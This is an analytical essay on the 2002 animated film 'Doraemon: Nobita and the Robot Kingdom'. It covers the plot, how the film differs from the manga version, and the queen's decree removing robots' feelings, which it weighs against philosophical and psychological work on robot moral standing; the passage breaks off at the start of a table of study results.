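# Doraemon: Nobita and the Robot Kingdom (2002) and robots' right to feelings

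## The film and its story

*Doraemon: Nobita and the Robot Kingdom* is a Japanese animated film for children, the 23rd feature in a series that began in 1980. Toho released it in Japan on 9 March 2002. In the story, four schoolchildren and a robot cat travel to a planet where a grieving queen has ordered her servants to remove every robot's feelings. The children and the cat help end the practice.

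The robot cat is Doraemon, the title character of a manga (comic) series that first appeared about 1970. He comes from the 22nd century to look after Nobita Nobi, a lazy, tearful and otherwise ordinary Tokyo schoolboy. The other children in the story include Nobita's friend Shizuka, the local bully Gian, and Suneo, whose family has money. Doraemon carries a vast stock of gadgets from the future, 1,963 of them by one professor's count, and they backfire about as often as they help. He is flawed too. An article in The Japan Times for the character's fiftieth anniversary recalled that in the first chapter Nobita's great-great-grandson introduces him by saying, "He's not that great of a robot." He gorges on bean-paste pancakes, tries to be strict with Nobita and nearly always gives in. The film's audience is therefore already fond of a robot with plenty of feelings and doesn't need to be persuaded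 that robots can have them.

Hiroshi Fujimoto (1933–96) and Motoo Abiko at first shared the pen name "Fujiko Fujio". Doraemon was Fujimoto's work, and he later signed it Fujiko F. Fujio. A new feature film has opened in Japanese cinemas almost every spring since 1980, and by 2020 the films had earned about ¥187 billion.

Tsutomu Shibayama directed the 2002 film at Shin-Ei Animation, from a screenplay by Nobuaki Kishima. It runs for about 80 minutes and was the last in the series that the studio animated on painted cels. Anime News Network's *Doraemon the Movie*, an entry in a user-edited encyclopedia, credits Fujiko F. Fujio with the original story. But he had died more than five years before the film came out, and the last long Doraemon story he worked on reached cinemas in 1997. The film's view of what people owe robots therefore probably comes from his successors, who built on his characters.

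*Robot Kingdom* took ¥2.31 billion in Japan, ranking fifth in MDWiki's *List of Japanese films of 2002*. These were Doraemon's lowest takings since 1995. The next film took slightly more, ¥2.54 billion, according to the official Japanese list *2003年（平成15年）興収10億円以上番組* ("Programmes that took a billion yen or more in 2003"). As its title suggests, that list counts whole programmes, including short films. Toho showed *Robot Kingdom* with two shorts, so the 2002 figure very likely covers all three.

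The film reached Hong Kong and Spain in 2004 and Taiwan in 2005. The Spanish distributor called it *Doraemon el gladiador*, after a scene in an arena. Titles and spellings vary by country. The English title appears with "in" as well as "and", and Queen Jeanne's name is also spelled Jannu or Shannu.

### The plot

The most detailed English account of the scenes is on TV Tropes, a fan-edited catalogue of storytelling devices. It covers the film and the manga (comic-book) version on a single page and often, but not always, specifies which it is describing. The summary below follows the film and marks where the manga differs.

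On a distant planet, a child is playing with a robot when the kingdom's soldiers, called guard robots, take it away for "remodelling". Other guard robots chase a robot mother, Maria, and her robot son, Poko. They catch Maria, but Poko and one of his pursuers vanish into a portal.

In Tokyo, Suneo shows off a robot dog. The children discuss what robot pets they would like, and everyone laughs at Nobita, who wants a jellyfish. Neither his mother nor Doraemon will get him one, so he takes Doraemon's spare pocket without asking and finds a device for ordering robots from the future. He accidentally orders a crowd of them, and Poko arrives with the delivery. The robots cause havoc across the city until Doraemon sends them back.

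Meanwhile, one of them has injected Suneo's dog, which starts to meow and then turns violent after Gian hits it on the head. Poko encounters the dog. According to TV Tropes, he rescues the children from it; in another synopsis, the children rescue him. Either way, he needs repairs, and the friends discover that he is a machine. Doraemon takes him to a secret laboratory (in the manga version, he examines him with X-ray glasses) but cannot repair him, and the friends set out by time machine for Poko's own planet.

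The stray guard robot chases them there and, in the film, hits a wall and explodes. In the manga, Doraemon flattens it on the way without destroying it. The time machine comes to rest on a ledge, Nobita sneezes, and they all fall off. Below, they meet Dr Chapek and his companion Kururimpa, who repair Poko. Chapek explains that humans and robots lived there in harmony until Queen Jeanne, after her father's death, decreed emotion removal, a forced alteration that leaves robots able to work but without feelings. One English synopsis calls the decree the "Robot Remodelling Order".

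Poko wants his mother back and slips away to look for her, but the queen's soldiers attack him. His friends rescue him, but the soldiers capture Doraemon. In prison Doraemon meets Maria, whom Jeanne has locked up but not altered. His captors then make him fight Kongfighter, a huge mechanical gorilla, in a robot arena. He wins, using different gadgets in the film and the manga version, and his friends break him out.

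They head west, not knowing that Queen Jeanne and her adviser Dester are tracking them. On the way, Dester turns on Jeanne and sends her over a cliff. In the film he sacrifices one of his own soldiers to do it, whereas in the manga he makes her robot steed malfunction. Poko comes across her and saves her. The friends then find the Rainbow Valley, a hidden place where humans and robots still live together as equals, and there Jeanne wakes and breaks down over what she has done. By then Dester has taken her throne.

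Jeanne, the friends and the people of the valley go back to repeal the decree. They get past the guard robots by forming a human chain, but Dester shuts them out of the palace, which then rises on spider-like legs and starts trampling the crowd. Nobita uses a gadget called the All Purpose Handler to control a giant statue from the arena. He controls it badly, and the statue tap-dances, hits itself on the head and spins in circles before it stumbles into two of the palace's supports and brings the palace down.

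Doraemon then runs unarmed into the collapsing building to find Maria, but they both end up in a rocket that Dester has sent towards the planet's moon. They are already saying goodbye to Poko and Nobita when Poko, who can hear where his mother is, brings them back. Dester turns out to be Chapek's brother. Once the time machine is working again, the friends leave, and the film ends with Nobita and Doraemon running to Nobita's mother. The other children run to their mothers during the credits.

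That ending suits a plot driven by lost parents. Jeanne's mother died when she was small, and Maria brought her up. *A compelling story with some strong emotional punches* (2024), a viewer's review on IMDb, adds that Maria also raised Poko, Jeanne's childhood playmate. So the robot who saves the queen after her fall is almost her brother, and the mother he has been searching for is, in effect, hers too.

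Queen Jeanne's decree to remove the robots' emotions is already in force when the story begins, and the film opens with a robot on its way to remodelling. The heroes are too late to prevent the decree and can only hope for its repeal. The main villain is Dester, who has exploited Jeanne's grief since her father died, tries to kill her once she is no longer useful, and is the heroes' opponent in the final battle. Short summaries, including the one that opens the TV Tropes page, are misleading on both points because they usually describe a tyrannical queen who wants to take away the robots' emotions and heroes who must stop her. It is still debatable how far Dester's influence excuses Jeanne, since she gave the order.

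### The manga version

The dates make it doubtful that the film was adapted from the manga version, which TV Tropes calls its "source material". The manga is volume 22 of the *Doraemon Long Stories*, a series of book-length adventures that ran in the magazine *CoroCoro Comic*. Yasunori Okada of Fujiko Pro, the company that carried on Fujimoto's work, drew it in two instalments, for February and March 2002. The first instalment came out only weeks before the premiere, which is too little time for a studio to paint an 80-minute film by hand.

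The order was usually clearer under Fujimoto, who typically serialised a long story over about six months, starting in the autumn, before the film came out in March. From 2001 the serial shrank to two instalments around the release date. Okada and the film-makers most likely worked in parallel from a common plan, but no available source shows who wrote what first. It is therefore safest to treat the manga and the film as separate versions, and not to use one as evidence of what happens in the other.

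Most of the differences between the manga and the film are small. Suneo finds the entrance to the Rainbow Valley in the manga, while Kururimpa finds it in the film. Jeanne and her father have red and black hair in the manga and are both blond in the film. Dester sits inside a larger suit of robot armour in the manga, but his armour is his own size in the film. A few changes affect how the story works. The manga introduces the All Purpose Handler early, during the chase through time. The film drops that scene, so the gadget Nobita wins with appears without any setup. The film also leaves out the scenes where others nurse Jeanne back to health and one where she cuts her hair. Her recovery therefore takes up less of the story, which matters when judging how convincing her change of heart is.

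### Names and earlier robot films

Several of the names appear to be borrowed from older robot fiction, though no source consulted here confirms this, and some of these inferences are stronger than others. The inference is strongest for Chapek. The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which manufactured workers rise against their makers, and a robot expert in a Japanese film is unlikely to share his surname by chance. Čapek credited the word to his brother Josef. Dr Chapek also has a brother, but this is weak evidence of a connection.

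Robby, one of the kingdom's robots, could be named after Robby the Robot in the American film *Forbidden Planet* (1956). Some cast lists spell his name "Robbie", which is also the title of an Isaac Asimov story about a robot nursemaid and the little girl who loves him. Asimov is a plausible influence either way, since the guard robots cannot attack humans, a limit that TV Tropes connects with his Three Laws of Robotics. The case for a borrowed name is weakest for Maria. In Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927), a robot takes on the appearance of a woman called Maria, but that robot is a malicious impostor, and the Virgin Mary is a far more obvious source for a gentle mother's name.

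The film also borrows from two earlier entries in its series, both directed by Shibayama, about conflict between robots and humans. In *Nobita and the Steel Troops* (1986), robots from the planet Mechatopia have abolished slavery among themselves and invade Earth to enslave humans instead. In *Nobita and the Tin Labyrinth* (1993), the people of the planet Chamocha let robots do everything for them until a robot called Napogisutora takes over and imprisons them. *Robot Kingdom* repeats parts of both, such as Nobita's envy of Suneo's new robot toy and the electric shocks that Doraemon suffers in captivity, but this time a human ruler endangers robots. Shūichirō Moriyama, who voiced Napogisutora, also voices Dester. In *Tin Labyrinth*, the heroes defeat the robots with a computer virus, and the people of Chamocha promise to rely on robots less. In *Steel Troops*, Shizuka travels back in time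 and asks the maker of the first two robots to reprogram them so that their descendants will never invade. He is too frail to finish, and Lilulu, a robot who has changed sides, completes the job knowing that it will erase her. Altering robots' minds to make humans safe, which was the happy though painful solution in *Steel Troops*, is the queen's policy in *Robot Kingdom*, and the heroes fight to repeal it.

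## The queen's case for removing robots' feelings

### The procedure

Guard robots arrest the robots whose feelings are to be removed. The guards carry spears that fire electric beams, and their robot dogs bite any robot that resists or runs. The captors weaken their prisoners with electric shocks, remove their feelings in a factory and return them to their owners as what TV Tropes calls "mere tools for mankind". TV Tropes does not separate the film's events from the manga's, but the film includes at least the arrest, in its opening scene, and the shocks, which Doraemon receives when he protests during an inspection. In *Doraemon*, FilmAffinity's catalogue entry for the film, the queen orders Dester to make the robots "simple tools". The soldiers also arrest humans who help robots escape. Many owners have grown fond of their robots and oppose the decree.

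The procedure's effects are clearest in Robby, a farm robot. Before his arrest, he takes breaks to play ball with his owners' daughter. (The film probably opens with that arrest, since the robot in the first scene is also playing with a child.) He comes back speaking in a monotone and refuses to play, telling her that his program covers only farm work. In the manga, he also bursts the girl's ball, which upsets her badly. The film leaves that scene out, but he still has no feelings when it last shows him, whereas the manga shows him with his feelings restored. According to Doraemon Wiki, a fan-edited encyclopedia, Jeanne announces at the end that every robot has its feelings back. That page mixes the two versions, so the procedure is certainly reversible in the manga but only probably reversible in the film. A reversible procedure is closer to a long anaesthetic than to death, though a robot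 being taken into the factory has no reason to expect the queen to change her mind.

Robots can also escape alteration by fighting in the arena, where winners keep their feelings and losers go to the factory. Kongfighter, the mechanical gorilla, has won 300 fights in a row when he meets Doraemon. After his one defeat, Jeanne orders the guards to take him away and alter him. Both versions last show him surrounded by robot soldiers while Doraemon gets away. According to a guess on TV Tropes, he was altered and later recovered.

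The arena is hard to reconcile with a concern for safety, because the winners keep their feelings. If feelings make robots dangerous to people, the strongest fighters are the last robots that should keep them. The prize also motivates robots only because they want to keep their feelings, so whoever set the rules knew that robots would lose something they valued.

### The king's death and what Jeanne concludes from it

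Jeanne's father, King Atom, treated humans and robots alike. He died on a construction site while saving a worker robot. According to TV Tropes, which does not specify a version of the story, he was saving it from a falling robotic crane. In the film, Maria tells Doraemon in prison that the king died in an accident. At the funeral, Dester told the grieving Jeanne that her father was dead because robots have emotions. She took the throne and, at his suggestion, issued the decree.

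The fan pages give Jeanne's conclusion but hardly any of her reasoning, and "robots with feelings caused his death" could mean two things. One is that the worker robot was to blame, which is how TV Tropes at one point describes Dester's version. The accounts of the accident don't support this, since the robot was in the way of a falling crane and no account mentions it doing anything wrong.

The more interesting reading is about the king. He would not have run under a crane to save a wheelbarrow. He ran because he thought there was someone there to save. Put as strongly as possible, the argument goes like this:

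1. People who believe that a robot has feelings will sometimes risk their lives for it.
2. A human life is worth more than a robot, which the kingdom can repair or replace.
3. Good sense won't reliably hold people back. The king had a daughter and a country depending on him, and he still did it.
4. If robots had no feelings, people would stop taking these risks.
5. So the kingdom should turn its robots into plain tools.

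The argument deserves to be taken seriously. TV Tropes lists the king's act under "Stupid Sacrifice", and the argument doesn't depend on the robot being at fault. If a lifeguard dies saving a swimmer, the town may be right to close the beach even though the swimmer did nothing wrong. But swimmers lose only an afternoon when a beach closes, while robots lose everything they feel when their emotions are removed. Jeanne leaves out that loss. She can do so only if robots lack moral standing, meaning that they cannot be wronged, and she has given no reason to think so. Even if a human life is worth more than a robot's, it doesn't follow that a robot's feelings are worth nothing.

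The fourth step is also weak. The king went under the crane because of his own feelings, which a factory for robots could not have removed. Robby's voice and manner change, but the accounts mention no change in his body, and the girl still wants to play with him. Real people also worry about machines that feel nothing. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the roboticist Joanna Bryson (2010) recalled working in the mid-1990s on a humanoid robot that did not function. Well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug it. If people can react that way to a machine that does not work, the king might well have gone under the falling crane for a silent Robby too.

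Poko, whom the soldiers never managed to alter, counts against Jeanne's case because he saves her life after her fall out of lasting fondness for her. His rescue proves little about robots in general, but Jeanne's argument has the same weakness, since she is generalising from one death.

### Why she spares Maria

In the film, Dester asks Jeanne why she has not had Maria altered. According to Doraemon Wiki, he suspects that Jeanne still thinks of Maria as her mother. Maria tries to talk Jeanne out of the decree but fails.

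The obvious objection is that Jeanne is being hypocritical, and it has some force. If she can't bring herself to have Maria's feelings removed, she presumably sees that removing them would destroy something that matters. She might reply that she is protecting her own last link to a mother, and that Maria's feelings matter only because she herself enjoys them. But the owners of all the other robots could say the same, and she has not exempted their robots.

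The exemption also supports the queen's claim that attachment to robots is strong enough to override a person's judgement, since she believes such attachment is dangerous and still exempts Maria from her own law because of it. But it doesn't show that these feelings make her judgement worse, because sparing Maria is the one decision from this part of her reign that she never has cause to regret.

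### Does Dester's treachery answer the argument?

Dester's own reasons for opposing robots' feelings are bad. He regards robots as slaves for humans and sees kindness and empathy as weaknesses, and his coup shows that he also wanted the throne. He passes for a robot for most of the story, which makes his advice more persuasive, because a robot who tells the grieving young queen that robots shouldn't have feelings seems to be speaking against his own interest. When his helmet breaks, it reveals a human face, which is a good reason to stop taking his word for anything.

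Dester's unmasking gives no reason to think that people will stop dying for robots. An honest adviser could have made the same argument to Jeanne, and its steps are as true or false as they were before, so it still needs a reply. The unmasking does bear on how she came to believe it. She heard the argument at her father's funeral from a man who stood to gain, so her conviction is poor evidence that it is sound.

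In the film, Nobita confronts the queen in the arena, but the 2024 IMDb reviewer complains that "barely a montage passes" before her change of heart. The reviewer found that Jeanne takes much more persuading in the manga, including a slap from Shizuka. Doraemon Wiki describes a longer sequence, apparently from the manga, in which a game of hide-and-seek with human and robot children helps Jeanne understand what her father intended. This sequence comes closest to answering the queen's case, because if the robot was worth saving, the king did not die because of a mistake, and the decree has nothing to correct. Film viewers have to work this out largely on their own, and could easily leave thinking that the policy was wrong because a villain proposed it.

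### Two philosophers with similar worries

Bryson gives an example very close to the king's accident when she writes that nobody should have to hesitate for an instant over whether to save a human or a robot from a burning building. Her chapter's title sounds harsher than her thesis, because by "slaves" she means "servants you own" and explicitly not people you own. She thinks it is wrong to let people believe that their robots are persons, partly because human time and attention are limited and a robot can absorb a lot of both. She also fears that armies and companies will blame robots for their own decisions.

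So Bryson would agree with Jeanne that the king should not have died for a robot, but her remedy is to change how robots are built. She thinks builders should back up a robot's memory continuously at another site, mass-produce its body and avoid making it look human, so that a robot lost in a fire can carry on in a new body. The kingdom's builders did roughly the opposite. Poko looks so human that the children realise he is a robot only when his ear falls off, and when he breaks down, Doraemon cannot repair him. Backups would have removed most of the king's reason to run under the crane, and the robots could have kept their feelings.

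Bryson's case also depends on robots having no feelings to lose. She argues that people choose a robot's goals, so it cannot mind frustration or rough treatment unless someone programs it to. She sees no reason to make a robot suffer and doubts that doing so is technically possible. In a later paper, *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, she writes that we are therefore "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to".

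In *Artificial Suffering*, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) worries that machines may suffer, which is nearly the opposite of Bryson's concern about what people will waste on them. He calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He argues that nobody can calculate the risk, because nobody has a good theory of consciousness or of suffering, and that sentient machines might one day outnumber humans.

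Metzinger proposes four conditions that any being must meet to suffer. It must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the pain as its own. It must have states that it wants to end. And it must be unable to step back from those states and recognise them as representations produced by its own mind. All four are necessary, but he does not claim that together they are enough to produce suffering. He also describes machines that might register damage and frustrated goals without suffering, because they would not identify with them.

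*On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023), a chapter that takes up Metzinger's argument, raises doubts about that prospect. Pain helps to regulate behaviour, and it may be impossible to keep that function without the suffering. In the story, removing a robot's emotions is supposed to leave its work intact, yet the altered Robby just waits for someone to give him a farm order. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) goes further and rejects Metzinger's call for a ban as unsound in its present form, arguing that it rests on a category error. That dispute matters much more for real machines than for Jeanne's kingdom, where the story stipulates that robots feel.

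Metzinger gives reducing suffering priority over increasing happiness, so a defender of the queen could argue that removing robots' emotions might be a mercy, since a robot without feelings presumably can't suffer. But he also holds that every being able to suffer has moral standing, and that the preferences of self-conscious machines must count whether those machines exist now or only in the future. The kingdom's robots clearly prefer to keep their feelings, because they run from the soldiers and fight in an arena to do so. The shocks on the way to the factory also cause suffering. And Jeanne wants the decree for the sake of people and never presents it as a kindness to robots.

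### Not creating feelings and taking them away

Bryson and Metzinger both want engineers not to build robots with feelings. If engineers comply, no robot loses anything, because the robot that would have had the feelings never exists. Jeanne's decree, however, applies to robots that already have feelings. Maria loves her son, and Poko wants his mother back. A couple who decide not to have a child wrong nobody, but that doesn't entitle them to harm a child they already have. Similarly, one can accept everything Bryson and Metzinger say about what to build and still hold that an existing robot has a right to feelings, in the narrow sense of a claim not to have its feelings taken away.

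The altered robots cannot provide evidence that the procedure was harmless. Robby does not complain after he comes home, but the procedure has removed the feelings that would have made him complain. The opinions that count are those of robots who have not yet been through the factory.

Jeanne could have followed Bryson and Metzinger by forbidding the kingdom's workshops to make any more robots with feelings, but this probably would not have satisfied her. Poko was her playmate when she was small, and he is still a little boy now that she is a young woman. Robots like him don't grow old, so even with a ban on new ones, the existing ones would remain indefinitely, and so would the risk that someone will die for them. To remove that risk, she has to alter robots who already feel, and neither Bryson's argument nor Metzinger's justifies that.

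## The case for letting robots keep their feelings

Queen Jeanne's opponents appeal to friendship between humans and robots, the care that robots give, and the likeness between robots and people, rather than refuting her reasoning step by step. The film tends to mix these arguments, but they don't all protect the same robots. One way to separate them is to ask what each would do for a robot that nobody loves. A right to feelings matters most to such a robot, because robots with fond owners already have someone to hide them or protest when the soldiers come.

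### Friendship

In the arena after Doraemon's fight, Nobita tells Jeanne that she is cruel and that robots are "friends, not tools to be used". According to TV Tropes, he makes this speech while saving Poko in the manga, but in the film he confronts Jeanne directly and the audience sees her react.

Nobita is right about his own life, since his best friend is a robot. But Jeanne could agree and still say that most robots in her kingdom are not his friends. If a robot's claim to its feelings depends on having a friend, a friendless robot has no claim, and a robot loses its claim when its only friend dies. Hardly anyone would accept a rule that denied human hermits a claim to their feelings because they had no friends.

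Nobita may mean, more broadly, that robots are the kind of being that can be a friend. Nobody can befriend a hammer, because a hammer can't like anyone back. On this reading, Nobita learned through friendship that robots can feel, and that ability protects the friendless robot too.

Kongfighter, the arena champion, is a good test because no account mentions him having a friend or a fond owner. When he loses, he demands to die rather than live with the defeat. Doraemon talks him out of it and asks whether he would like to escape too. In TV Tropes' *Characters from Doraemon*, Kongfighter replies that Doraemon's kindness is a treasure and that Doraemon mustn't let anyone remove it. Kongfighter then holds off the soldiers while the others run. Doraemon is kind to him before they are friends, which is more than Nobita's argument strictly requires.

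The heroes are less generous to the guard robots. They don't seem to think again about the one that explodes after chasing them through time. Dester's walking palace seems to trample several guards, and no account mentions anyone mourning the guard robots. It is unclear from the sources whether guard robots have feelings, but if they do, they are the story's best example of robots that nobody loves.

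### Care

The case from care rests mostly on what the robots do. Maria raises Jeanne. When falling rocks trap Maria during the escape, she lets the soldiers take her and urges Poko to go on alone. Doraemon Wiki's *Queen Jeanne* adds a childhood story, which may come from a manga-only prequel, in which Poko accidentally tears Jeanne's four-leaf clover and risks his life to find her another. After Jeanne's fall, Poko saves her even though she resists his help.

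Maria and Doraemon say goodbye from the rocket, expecting to die. They tell the children in their care that looking after them has been a pleasure and that the children will now have to stand on their own feet. Maria also tells Jeanne that she will always love her as a daughter. The 2024 reviewer on IMDb found this scene "especially heartwrenching".

The farewell puts Doraemon in a mother's position. *What Doraemon, the Earless Blue Robot Cat from the 22nd Century* (Marshall, 2016) makes the same comparison, based on an analysis of 16 television episodes. Doraemon's job is to look after Nobita and improve his character. Marshall argues that he does the first as an ideal Japanese mother would, with endless affectionate indulgence, but fails at the second because he can't say no. Nobita's actual mother barely matters in these episodes. Marshall is describing a cultural ideal of motherhood,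 which he distinguishes from how any particular mother behaves.

Román Jaime (2024) reads the series differently in *La reflexión ética de la sociedad japonesa*. She sees Doraemon as a true friend who teaches Nobita to accept the consequences of his actions, and not only as a protector or helper. The film gives some support to both readings. Nobita ignores Doraemon's refusal to get him a robot pet, but by the climax he is the one who thinks of using the statue.

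Marshall is mainly interested in whether a real Doraemon could help look after old people. He takes up a question from Sherry Turkle, a researcher at MIT, who asks whether the performance of care is care enough. A machine might take care of people without caring about them. Marshall cites a French focus group in which one participant said that a robot had an expressive face and another answered, "An expressive face is not an expression." He admits he is somewhat unsettled, but he concludes that elderly people and their carers would want a Doraemon. He thinks nobody could ask more of a robot if it let them enjoy life as much as Nobita does.

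That answer may be sensible for the people who receive the care, but it is dangerous for Jeanne's robots. If performed care is enough, an engineer could remove a robot's feelings, keep the performance, and leave every human as well off as before, so the argument from care would give no reason to protect any robot's feelings.

The story avoids this problem because Robby, the farm robot, loses his feelings and his willingness to play at the same time. The case would be harder to judge if Robby came home from the factory feeling nothing but still threw the ball and laughed. The girl might never notice. If the queen has still done something wrong, it must be because of what he has lost, and he would have lost just as much if he had never played with anyone.

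Gratitude is too narrow a basis for robots' right to feelings. Jeanne owes Maria her upbringing and Poko her life, which makes it worse that she imprisons one and hunts the other. But she owes those debts to only two robots, and an argument based on them would not protect a surly machine that digs ditches and has never comforted a child. Making robots earn their feelings by being good to people is also uncomfortably close to Dester's view that robots exist to serve.

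### Likeness

One argument for letting robots keep their feelings is their likeness to humans, which the film shows in the human chain at the palace gate. Dr Chapek reminds everyone that guard robots can't attack humans. In Doraemon Wiki's account, Jeanne then tells the crowd to join hands and walk forward, and the guards malfunction because they can't tell the humans from the robots. TV Tropes emphasizes the ban on attacking humans more, and adds that Jeanne stands at the front with other humans to protect the robots.

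These explanations support different morals. If the guards can't tell humans from robots, the two are so alike that a rule protecting humans also protects robots. If the humans are simply in the way, they are brave, but the plan would work even if the robots behind them were nothing like people.

The idea that the guards can't tell the robots from the humans is odd if taken literally. The guards have spent the whole story picking out robots, including Maria and Poko, who look human, and Doraemon, a blue cat, doesn't look human at all. Perhaps the joined hands confuse them, or a shock to one person would pass to the next, but no source explains it.

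The chain can protect robots that nobody loves, because the guards don't check who is fond of whom. A stranger in the line is as safe as Poko, but someone has to take the stranger's hand first. When Poko goes looking for his mother alone, the soldiers attack him.

The argument that robots should keep their feelings because they are like humans depends on which likeness counts. If looks count, Maria qualifies and Kongfighter doesn't, which is absurd given how he behaves. If the ability to fear, grieve and want things counts, Kongfighter qualifies, and so does a robot that nobody has ever met. This second version is the best argument the story offers, because it depends only on what happens inside the robot. It assumes that the robots really do feel, but Jeanne must accept that, since she orders their feelings removed.

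Dester's punishment also supports letting robots keep their feelings. He is human, and his contempt for robots has nearly killed a crowd. According to Doraemon Wiki, Chapek tells his robot cook, Onabe, to lock Dester up until he changes his ways. Nobody suggests taking him to the factory to have his hatred removed. If robots are like people in the ways that matter, it may be right to lock up a dangerous robot, but not to alter its mind. No character makes this comparison, though it would have been a good reply to the queen, who thinks robots' feelings are a threat.

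### How Jeanne changes her mind

Nobita's speech and Poko's calls to Jeanne in the arena have some effect, but they don't persuade her to drop her decree, and moments later she sends the guards after them. She changes her mind only after living among robots again in the Rainbow Valley.

In the film this happens so fast that the IMDb reviewer, who liked the premise, saw the speed as the main failing. That is one viewer's opinion, but TV Tropes' comparison with the manga confirms that the film's Jeanne is much nicer and changes her mind sooner. The film's cuts and changes don't affect how the story ends, as TV Tropes says, but they do leave less of an explanation for why it ends that way.

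In the manga, Jeanne is still bitter while Shizuka and Poko look after her, and she slaps Poko when he brings her a glass of water. Shizuka slaps her back and tells her that she is alive only because of Poko's kindness and doesn't deserve to be queen. The IMDb reviewer wanted this scene in the film, partly because it would have given Shizuka something to do. She is mostly "the nice one" in the films, but in the ordinary stories she can be blunt and quick to anger.

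The slap doesn't persuade Jeanne either. She runs away and hides. A group of human and robot children find her and ask her to play hide-and-seek, and when she refuses, they tag her anyway and scatter. She remembers playing with Poko when she was little and starts looking for the children. She finds Poko behind a nearby tree. She accepts him as her brother again and promises to free Maria and stop the removal of robots' emotions.

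It isn't clear whether the game is in the film. Doraemon Wiki describes it without naming a version and notes only that the slap is missing from the film. The wiki lists just three differences, far fewer than TV Tropes, so the game's absence from that list is weak evidence that the film includes it. But in the wiki's account, Jeanne is hiding because she ran away after the slap, so the film would have needed another way to begin the game. The full sequence most likely comes from the manga, though a shortened version could be part of the film's montage.

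Jeanne changes her mind after spending time with robots, not because of arguments. Spending time with someone is a normal way to find out what they are like, though relying on it may seem a weakness because people also become fond of things like cars. But Jeanne already had this evidence. She grew up with Maria and Poko and issued the decree anyway, so her time in the valley can only remind her of what she had pushed aside in her grief.

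It also matters which robots win Jeanne over. Maria and Poko love her, and she once loved them, but the robot children in the game are strangers who just want another player. Without them, the film would lose the clearest moment when Jeanne warms to robots she has no history with.

### What the robots win

According to the Doraemon Wiki, Jeanne cancels emotion removal and restores the robots' feelings in her closing announcement, and she, Maria and Poko promise to make the kingdom a utopia for humans and robots.

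The robots therefore get what a right to feelings requires, but only by order of the queen who took it away. The sources mention no law that would bind the next ruler and no robot with a say in government. The council isn't much of a safeguard, since it accepted Dester as ruler once it believed that Jeanne was dead. An unloved robot is therefore safe only as long as the queen stays kind. The sources also don't mention robots being paid or no longer having owners, so Robby presumably goes back to the farm.

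### Robots from a shop

Ownership also makes the opening awkward. When Nobita asks for a robot pet, Doraemon takes offence and goes off on a date with a cat called Mii-chan. He is presumably hurt because he is a robot himself and his best friend has just asked to own one.

Nobita then orders robots from a department store in the future. Many that arrive are characters from older stories by Doraemon's creators. One, a robot copy of the cartoon ghost Q-Taro, politely wishes Doraemon "Good day". Doraemon and Nobita send them all back to spare the city more trouble, and no account mentions anyone asking the robots whether they want to go. Poko comes in the same delivery, and the friends travel to another planet for him.

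Returning a robot to the shop doesn't strictly contradict its right to feelings, because it keeps its feelings there and the right doesn't include a right not to be merchandise. The scene is also a kind of joke the series has made hundreds of times, in which Nobita misuses something from the future and it gets out of hand. But "friends, not tools" implies more than a right to feelings, because people don't order their friends and return the ones they don't want. Doraemon seems to see this when Nobita asks for a pet, and to forget it once the robots are wrecking Tokyo.

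Some people in Japan now feel a similar affection for robots they have bought. Gray (2026), in *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, a master's thesis based on fieldwork there, describes owners who regard their companion robots as family. She interviewed an older man in Tokyo who volunteers for Robot Friendly, a scheme that gives stickers to shops where customers may bring their robots. He lives with SAKURA, a LOVOT, which is a small robot designed for affection. He mentioned Doraemon as one reason Japanese people find it natural to have a robot at home. When Gray asked whether SAKURA has a heart, he said that he feels it, but understands that a computer creates it. A robotics researcher at Waseda University also told her that the Japanese habit of befriending robots began with manga and animation.

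Gray warns against concluding from these remarks that Doraemon expresses how Japan sees robots. She treats them as a vocabulary that particular robotics communities use to explain and justify their work, not as evidence of one Japanese worldview. Her interviewees had also chosen to build robots or live with them, so their views are a poor guide to what other people in Japan think. And they were talking about Doraemon or manga in general, so their remarks are weak evidence of the influence of one film from 2002.

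In September 2025 Robot Friendly presented its own "New Three Laws of Robotics", which it also calls promises. Isaac Asimov's original laws bind only robots, as does the rule that stops the kingdom's guards from attacking people. The first new promise binds people too, since it requires people and robots to treat each other's existence with respect. Taken literally, it covers even a robot that nobody loves. But a member of the project team told Gray that they are concerned with people who live with robots, and he distinguished these robots from the ones in factories and service jobs. He clearly had robots like SAKURA in mind, but probably not ones like the construction robot that Jeanne's father died to save.

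## Where the two sides part, and what children believe

The film treats robots as able to feel, and Queen Jeanne and Nobita both accept this, though real people dispute it. They disagree about whether feeling is enough to give a robot moral standing. Jeanne's decree is based on the view that it isn't. The heroes hardly discuss whether a robot's rights stop at keeping its feelings or also include wages, a vote and freedom from ownership.

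Philosophers who write about real machines are more explicit. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) assume that a being has moral standing if it is sentient, meaning it has conscious states such as pleasure and pain, and can act on its desires. Poko misses his mother and sets out to find her, so he meets both conditions. Schwitzgebel and Sebo offer this assumption only as a starting point and invite readers to substitute their own theory.

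Others think looking for inner properties is a mistake. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), David Gunkel argues that this approach fails and should be replaced by a relational one, and Mark Coeckelbergh holds that moral status grows through social practices. This view suits Nobita's "friends, not tools", but it fits the farm robot Robby less well. The farmer's daughter still wants to play with him after the factory, so her side of the relationship survives, but he has lost something that mattered.

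The same paper cites an experiment by Ladak and colleagues (2024) on what makes people give an AI moral consideration. Among 1,163 participants, four features stood out: a physical body, helpful behaviour, independent decisions and emotional expression. *Alignment Is Not Enough* counts this in favour of the relational view. But the experiment shows what influences people, and they can be influenced by the wrong things. Judging by helpfulness, for example, would favour Maria over Kongfighter, who is much less obliging but has just as much to lose.

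Studies of children have the same limit. They show what children believe about robots, not whether robots feel.

### Experience, agency and age

Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025), in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, told 116 children aged 4 to 13 about a character called Drew. For some children Drew was a boy, for others a robot or a toy bear. A boy called Matt pushed Drew to the ground and, in a separate incident, called him a mean name. The researchers asked how much this hurt Drew and whether Matt should get in trouble. They also asked about two sides of Drew's mental life, which psychologists measure separately: experience (here anger, fear, hunger and happiness) and agency (self-control, memory, communication and planning). They turned the answers into scores from 0 for "no" to 3 for "a lot", with 2 meaning "a little bit". Then they gave the same task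 to 156 adults in the United States. The average scores were:

| | Children: boy | Children: robot | Children: bear | Adults: boy | Adults: robot | Adults: bear |
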